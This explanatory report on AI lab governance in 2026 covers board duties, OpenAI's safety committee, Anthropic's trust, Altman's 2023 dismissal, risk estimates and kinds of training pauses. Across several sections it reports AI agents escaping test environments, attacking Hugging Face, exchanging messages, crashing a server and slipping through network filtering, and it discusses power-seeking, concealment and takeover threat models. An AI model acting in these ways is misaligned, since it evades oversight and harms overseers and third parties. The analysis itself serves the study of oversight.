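Both accounts are consistent with sensitive information having reached people OpenAI didn't want to have it, but they differ on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. An outsider can't settle this without the company's evidence. Whoever is right, cautious employees will talk less with outside evaluators if they can't tell which conversations are allowed.

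The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. On November 16, the company announced a pilot programme with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

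### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years in the industry, mostly at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his public statement that "neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon said the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

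Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his account is weaker evidence of corner-cutting than the headlines suggest. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is close to the reasoning in the race models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead, which corresponds to a high value of e in the 2013 model.

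Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have missed a good deal. But he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and people rarely give up that much money for a view they don't hold. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as strongly.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic responded the next day. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He said he believed "Anthropic is trying its best," but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." The 10% figure is a personal estimate. His remark about the plan is stronger evidence, because he works on alignment and the admission reflects poorly on his employer.

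### Commercial reasons to be careful

Safety and speed often go together, although the race models assume that safety work slows a lab down. Training on human preferences made early AI assistants both more useful and better behaved. A lab that can't trust its agents has to check their work, which takes up researchers' time. Pursuing Altman and Brockman's "harmony" between safety and capabilities can therefore make business sense.

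Unsafe products can also lose customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this risk in a race model. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but one that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast as its only rival, its market share rises from 50% to 60%. It would still earn more on average by being careful if the chance of being found out is more than one in six. This calculation leaves out the cost of the precautions and any final prize for winning the race, either of which could make skipping them the more profitable choice.

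Labs have the strongest commercial incentive to prevent failures that customers notice quickly and can trace to the company. A company whose coding agent deletes a client's files will lose business within days. A model that behaves well for years and fails only when it has much more power gives customers no warning.

Legal liability has a similar limit. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. They have good reason to spend on preventing ordinary accidents, but too little reason to prevent the largest ones. In Gan's model, too, labs consider only their own losses, even when they decide together.

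A serious accident could also hurt companies that did not cause it. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that a disaster could set off a public backlash and excessive regulation. That gives the whole industry a reason to be careful, but each company bears only part of the harm from its own recklessness, so it still has an incentive to race.

The commercial reply is more convincing about staffing, because headcounts and budgets measure effort rather than results. A lab can reuse a good monitoring method on every later model, so it doesn't need twice as many safety researchers each time it doubles in size. Headcounts are even less informative when AI agents do alignment experiments for $22 an hour. The Hugging Face attack happened partly because OpenAI had left existing safeguards switched off, and a larger research team might not have changed that. A sudden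 loss of experienced safety staff is still a bad sign, because they supply the judgement that agents lack.

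## What can a board see, and what can it do?

A board that receives reassuring safety reports has to decide whether to believe them, and it can satisfy the law without investigating very deeply. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' basic duties.

### What directors owe

Every director has a duty of care, which means becoming reasonably informed before making a decision. Courts seldom second-guess the decision itself. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith made a legitimate choice, even if it lost the company a lot of money. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

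Directors can act in bad faith by failing to monitor their company. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in penalties and repayments over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. The Delaware Supreme Court later held that directors are liable if they set up no reporting system, or set one up and then knowingly ignored it. Shareholders rarely win such cases.

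Shareholders did better in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. Managers had received a series of worrying test results. The board had no food safety committee, did not require managers to report on food safety, and set aside no regular time to discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a lower court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety when two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

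A lab whose board never discussed safety results would be in a similar position to Blue Bell. But a board that set up a committee, read the reports and then approved a disastrous release would probably not be liable, because the test is whether directors tried to stay informed, not whether they decided well. Courts have applied the test mainly to companies that broke the law, and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. Until recently no American law dealt specifically with catastrophic risk from AI, so directors could have argued that it was an ordinary business risk, but new state laws weaken that argument.

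Both labs' businesses are public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pursue a public purpose alongside profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

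Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost a lab $1 billion in profit and cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would cost the lab $20 billion and everyone else $500 billion. On average, the delay saves the lab $200 million, which is less than the $1 billion it costs, and saves everyone else $5 billion. The board of an ordinary company would have to argue that the delay served shareholders in some other way, such as protecting the company's reputation. A public benefit corporation's board can count the $5 billion directly.

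The board could also decide to release the model anyway, because the law does not fix how much weight each interest gets. Under Delaware law, informed and disinterested directors can strike any balance unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, which excludes anyone else an accident would harm. In a private company they need to own 2% of the shares, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's share price in late November 2026, 2% of the company was worth about $30 billion, so its listing made such a lawsuit far easier to bring.

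A nonprofit has no shareholders, so someone else has to enforce its directors' duties. For OpenAI's nonprofit, that is partly the job of Delaware's attorney general, who represents its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity."

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has two boards. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds and sells the models. OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI left the nonprofit in control and, in October 2025, agreed to commitments.

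Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety and security. In the example of the delayed model, they would have to ignore the $1 billion. This is much stricter than Anthropic's balancing duty, but directors could still consider profit as a means to the mission. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to earn enough to stay ahead of less careful competitors.

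The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases its models. The agreement promises the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require extra precautions or halt a release, even if the model is within every risk threshold OpenAI has set. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

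The committee has used these powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's May 2026 court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had held up other releases by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter reported no pushback from the company. The public does not know when or why the committee stepped in.

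A right to stop releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were in an internal test. The committee's approval right might cover such tests, but OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack.

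The committee may also lack the means to find out for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In court, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." The campaign is critical of OpenAI, which may have assigned staff without announcing it. The California agreement requires the company to publish an annual report on its mission, and the company could use that report to disclose whether the committee has staff.

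When the campaign published its review in September, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most directors were supervising themselves. The agreement requires a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board in September, would meet this requirement if he stays off the company's board.

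### Anthropic's trust and the stock market

Anthropic's board has seven seats. An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors, and shareholders elect the other three. The Trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic emphasises that the trustees own no stock in the company and receive none of its profits, so they don't lose money if caution reduces those profits.

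The trustees are not completely detached from the company, however. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might want a job at the company has some reason to stay on good terms with its management. The four trustees remaining in late October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Trust as a good governance body but "not an AI safety body."

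The Trust's majority is also fragile. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, can break a tie if he has no conflict of interest, so the shareholders' side could have won a contested vote. loops also pointed out that the agreement governing the Trust was not public, so outsiders couldn't check whether shareholders could dissolve the Trust.

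Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, but public shareholders gained very little control. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and everyone else with voting shares divides the remaining 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that ordinary holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The one exception is that if most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public vote.

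The structure therefore protects the board from shareholders who want it to take more risks, but gives the founders a great deal of power. Employees' shares carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

A board can face financial pressure without anyone casting a vote. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026. If the board held back a model for a year, revenue would fall, but most of these payments would still be due. The share sale raised about $117 billion, more than enough to cover the first year's payments, so the pressure should build gradually. A fall in the share price would also immediately affect employees who own shares.

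ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, a technology policy expert at Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly." Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk would run the company badly, his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders required them to accept it. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public and refused.

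A stock market listing also has advantages for oversight. A listed company must regularly publish its accounts and its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Executives who exaggerate a model's safety to the board may hesitate to repeat the claim in a public filing.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company but failed to enforce its most important decision, the dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. It appointed the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, then replaced her when she tried to bring Altman back. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of later remarks by Murati, reports that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening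 to leave and join Altman at Microsoft. Altman returned after five days. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

The day after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices, though many people assumed that the board had seen something dangerous. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board." Lightcap was on Altman's management team and had no vote on the decision. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board and found that trust had broken down, that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

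Helen Toner, one of the four directors, also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. In a 2024 interview reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she accused Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board." The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

Some of the alleged deception concerned safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, based on interviews with insiders. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later found out that the committee had approved only one. Altman also kept quiet about a trial of GPT-4 that Microsoft had run in India without the committee's approval.

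Murati described a similar incident under oath in 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman had said the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether Altman had told the truth, Murati answered "no." The jury rejected Musk's case, but it concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled anyone.

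These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A board could dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believed him, without disagreeing with him about how safe the models were. If some of the statements it doubted were about safety approvals, safety was part of the problem even though no dangerous model prompted the decision. But the motives remain in dispute. Toner said Altman had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's safety approach unfavourably with Anthropic's. Her critics can cite that quarrel as a personal reason for her to want him gone.

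The reasons the board gave way are clearer. Its members were reluctant to explain themselves, even when Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to justify the decision or resign, and said the leadership would otherwise quit. Staff had to choose between a leader they knew and directors who offered no evidence. They also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion would have let many of them cash out. If the directors had held out, they could have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost nearly everyone who knew how to run it. Murati, who had privately expressed doubts about Altman's leadership, has said that the company would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned.

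A board that might one day dismiss its chief executive could prepare by collecting written evidence, taking legal advice on how much of it to share with staff, and choosing a successor who supports the decision. It could also use smaller powers earlier. For example, it could delay one model until the safety committee has confirmed every approval, which doesn't make employees choose between the board and the chief executive.

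Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, drew the more pessimistic lesson that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." The delays Kolter described are some evidence against this, since the company apparently accepted them without resisting. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what they cost, and a committee has not yet shown that it can stop something the company's finances depend on.

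### A director's estimate of the risk

Christiano is an unusual director because he has studied alignment for most of his career and believes that the company he helps oversee may contribute to a catastrophe. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 9, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

His argument combines the prospect of an intelligence explosion with the dangers of training agents to maximize reward. He thinks that within several months AI may be able to do all AI research, though this could take several years. Six months after that, the field could have made more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented. He considers the incidents of 2026 evidence that agents trained to maximize reward may really seek power and hide what they are doing.

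Christiano joined because he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion," and because the safety committee needs technical expertise. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together, these numbers imply that he expects the danger to rise. The chance of getting through the first year is 96%, and the chance of getting through all three is 85%. If the first year goes well, the chance of getting through the next two is therefore:

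0.85 / 0.96 ≈ 0.885

If the risk is the same in both of those years, the chance of getting through each is the square root of 0.885, or about 0.941. That is a risk of about 5.9% a year, nearly one and a half times the first year's 4%. If it had stayed at 4%, the three-year total would have been 11.5% rather than 15%.

For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of a one in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core, and a one in 100,000 chance per year of a large early release of radioactive material. Christiano's 4% is 400 times the first figure and 4,000 times the second.

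This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the benchmarks apply to a single reactor and Christiano's estimate covers the whole AI industry. The United States has about 94 reactors. If each just met the benchmark for a large release, the chance of at least one such release in the country would be about 0.09% a year. Christiano's figure is still more than 40 times higher, for an event that could do far more harm. Even if he overestimates the risk tenfold, the actual risk would be about four times higher.

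The two kinds of number also have different sources. Nuclear engineers calculate theirs from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and from the combinations of failures that would cause an accident. Christiano calls his estimates a statement of his subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise or stable model. The comparison therefore shows how far a lab is from being able to give a regulator the kind of evidence a reactor operator must produce, but it can't establish that AI is more dangerous than nuclear power.

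Christiano gave several more figures in November, and they are easy to confuse because they describe different events.

| When and where | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, written statement | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| September, written statement | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| November, lecture | Misaligned AI disrupts normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | "Maybe 20 percent" |
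| November, lecture | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as possible | Not given | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November, podcast | AI takeover | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

The last estimate may not be a large increase on 4%, because its wording is loose enough to include 4%, which is closer in proportion to 10% than to 1%. He had probably become more worried, though. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited hundreds of recent mathematical results from AI systems and METR's findings about Anthropic as reasons for changing his view.

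Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board gives him a vote on the committee that can halt a release. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, objects that holding the seat undermines his warning, because anyone who believed it would be trying to shut the company down. But resigning would not stop OpenAI. Whether he is right to serve depends on whether the committee is willing to use its power, which he can't control alone.

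He spoke in November as a private citizen, not for the board. A director has to keep most of what the board learns confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of his concern comes from inside information. In the podcast interview with Patel, he said that the labs' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for the labs to notice when things start to go wrong.

### How bad news reaches a board

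Because directors rely heavily on managers for information, bad news can get lost even if nobody lies. An engineer may report an odd result, a team leader may decide that the test was probably faulty, and a vice-president may leave it out of a short presentation. If a serious problem has to pass through four levels of management, and each passes it on 80% of the time, the board hears about it only 41% of the time. If staff can also go directly to the board, and half of such problems arrive that way whether or not managers pass them on, the figure rises to 70%.

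News of the Hugging Face incident could have stopped at several points. Not For Private Gain says that a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but did not understand what this meant. A board can't rely on managers to judge what is important if nobody has recognised the danger. It can instead set triggers in advance, such as requiring staff to tell the safety committee within a day whenever an agent gets out of its test environment, even if the escape looks harmless.

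Staff will use a direct channel only if they don't expect to be punished for it. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. One safety researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up his shares to remain free to speak. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. While the clause was in force, the board could learn very little from a lack of complaints from former staff. The dismissal of three monitoring researchers in 2026 may also keep people quiet.

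Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer may not retaliate against employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. It must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, the developer doesn't have to share it with that director. The reporting channel is probably the most useful part of the law for a board, because it brings in concerns that no manager has chosen to pass on.

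A board can also learn from outside auditors. At a listed American company, a committee of independent directors hires and oversees the financial auditor, so that managers can't easily replace one who asks awkward questions. A lab's board could do the same for safety. It could also read what the public can't, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Auditors still need access to the right evidence. One who tested only finished models, for example, would have missed agents that escaped during an internal test.

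### The new rules

Several American rules now require labs to produce information that a board can use. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the newer state laws. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports the White House deadlines.

| Source of the rule | Main requirements for large developers | Date |
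|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | Annual independent audits | Law takes effect at the start of 2027, audits start in 2028 |
| White House agreement with six companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | December 31, 2026 |
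| White House agreement with six companies | Minimum standards for internal controls | January 31, 2027 |

The fines are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The law may have a larger effect through directors' duties. Once it requires a lab to follow its safety framework, ignoring the framework is a legal violation, and *Caremark* requires directors to make a good-faith effort to watch for such violations.

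This gives labs a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its older Preparedness Framework, to comply with the California law and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a weaker version. The new framework lacks the older one's provision for stopping further development when a model reaches critical capabilities. It also applies mainly to released models, while the older one covers models in internal use. Only a breach of the new framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under the California law. A director who hears that the company complies with its framework should ask which framework is meant.

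Reporting deadlines have a similar weakness, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Reuters reported in July that OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have helped only after OpenAI realised this.

The White House deadlines come before the Illinois audits and apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadlines come from voluntary commitments, so a company that missed one would not necessarily break the law. The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may leave the scope of the audit to whoever negotiates them. Directors could use that month to make sure the contracts cover internal testing and let the auditor report to the board without management present.

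## Would slowing down make things safer?

A board that thinks safety work is falling behind can speed that work up or slow capability work down. Slowing down is the harder decision because the company loses money immediately, competitors may not follow, and if nothing goes wrong, the directors may never learn whether the delay was the reason. They also need to know what they are approving, because people use the word "pause" for several very different measures.

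### Four kinds of slowdown

A lab can delay releasing a finished model to customers. This gives testers more time and prevents the public from misusing the model, but it doesn't limit how the lab uses it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and a lab could spend the whole delay using its unreleased model to build the next one.

A lab might pause one kind of training, such as reinforcement learning on its newest models, until it has secured the environments those models train in. This would free its researchers and chips for other projects.

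A capability cap limits how capable AI systems may become until their developers can show that stronger ones would be safe. It has no set end date, and it requires a way to measure capability.

In an agreed halt, several companies or countries stop the same work together. Nobody falls behind by stopping, which removes the incentive to cut corners that the race models describe. But every participant must be able to check that the others have stopped.

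### Where the computing power went

OpenAI paused part of its training after the July 2026 incident. Heath's article for Time, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI describes a narrower pause. It says that on July 20 it shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Some other research resumed under stronger controls, and most of the computing power for Astra, its newest class of models, went to testing safety and security improvements.

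On August 7, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, so OpenAI required the model to run in more secure environments. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

These percentages have different bases, so a common unit makes them easier to compare. Suppose Astra-class models had 100 units of computing power before the restriction. They lost about 59, and the other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. That was a 17.2% increase for the other models, so they must have started with about 293. The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384, or by a little over 2%.

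OpenAI imposed the restriction for security rather than to slow its research, so the figures don't mean the restriction failed. They cover one week of reinforcement learning at one company, and they measure chips rather than results. Work on weaker models probably advances the frontier less, though researchers can carry a better training method from one model to the next.

In July, by contrast, shutting down the training service sharply reduced computing power for reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their ways of working. A pause seems to slow a lab a great deal if it affects something many teams depend on, and much less if it affects one model. A board that approves a partial pause should therefore ask for the total computing power used in capability work before and after. It could also decide in advance where the spare chips go. If OpenAI had given those 50 units to safety work,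 safety researchers would have gained half of Astra's original share.

OpenAI's pause in September was broader. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says the pause covered training, evaluation and any tool use by the latest models, but not ChatGPT or other public products. Five days before the pause, an agent in a training environment had found a gap in the network filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with more alignment measures.

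OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That condition lets OpenAI decide when it has been met. A board could instead specify a test that the new safeguards must pass and have someone outside the training team run it.

### Anthropic's six weeks

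News reports of Anthropic's November 30 announcement describe the pause in two ways. Eadicicco reported a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Amodei had delayed training of the company's next-generation model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, added that pre-training had moved from November to January. These accounts are compatible, because a model that starts training later will also come out later, but postponing a training run is different from holding back a finished model.

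Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently don't mind a short delay, but the rise is little evidence of how they would react to a long one.

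Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this wait could get longer over time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

AI Futures Project has modelled how long these measures would delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results, which are very uncertain. A 14-day wait after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to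 five months. The six-week delay to pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

A six-week delay in training can slow progress by only a few days because research continues in the meantime. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the estimate that Chan and colleagues use, six more weeks of research make the same training run about 24% more efficient. The delayed model would also be better. But Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training the model, and a delay can achieve that even if it barely slows progress. Directors need to know whether a delay is meant to slow progress or to improve security and alignment, because they would judge its success differently.

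### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

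They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a lab gives the model a passage of N words and records the probability p that the model assigned to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has two words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

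Any lab can calculate perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is relevant to safety because Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as text prediction improves. But perplexity is a poor measure of what an agent can do. Two systems built on equally good text predictors can differ greatly in ability, depending on their later training and how long they can reason. Perplexity is also an odd basis for a limit set relative to human ability, since language models already predict text better than people do.

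Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The proposal leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI took a similar position in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where it supported a democratic decision on the limits but admitted that it did not yet know how to design the process.

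### What more time would buy

A pause can make AI safer only if people use the time well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this is why calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying alignment in them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent it on alignment.

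His more immediate worry is that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers on a huge scale. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, this could happen by September 2027, but the audits that Illinois will require of large developers don't begin until 2028. Chan and colleagues make the related point that an intelligence explosion would leave governments less time to respond, and even to agree on slowing down.

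Another reason to slow down is that some mistakes can't be undone. A lab that pauses too soon loses time and money but can restart its training run, while one that pauses too late may be unable to retrieve a stolen model or stop an agent that has copied itself onto thousands of computers. It therefore makes sense to accept a higher risk of pausing too soon in order to lower the risk of pausing too late. This doesn't justify an unlimited delay, because waiting has drawbacks too.

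### What a slowdown could cost

Pachocki says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and people need strong, well-aligned models to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. Pachocki warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness, but a badly designed slowdown could leave defenders worse off.

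Delaying a model's release can leave defenders less time to prepare for attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out 64 days before anyone could download a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Companies had those 64 days to look for weaknesses in their own software with Anthropic's model before an attacker could run a similar one without Anthropic's safeguards. If Anthropic had kept its model from everyone for another six weeks and Kimi's release date had stayed the same, companies would have had 22 days. A lab can avoid this problem by giving vetted defenders early access while it delays the general release. This is a stronger argument against withholding finished models than against training the next generation more slowly, particularly if attackers would also have to wait for that generation.

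Safety research can also depend on capability work, as chain-of-thought monitoring depended on reasoning models. A lab that paused today would still have its current models to study, which Amodei calls an almost endless source of insight. But it could not study problems that appear only in more capable systems. MIRI expects many such problems, so researchers might learn less about superintelligence from a pause at today's level than Amodei hopes.

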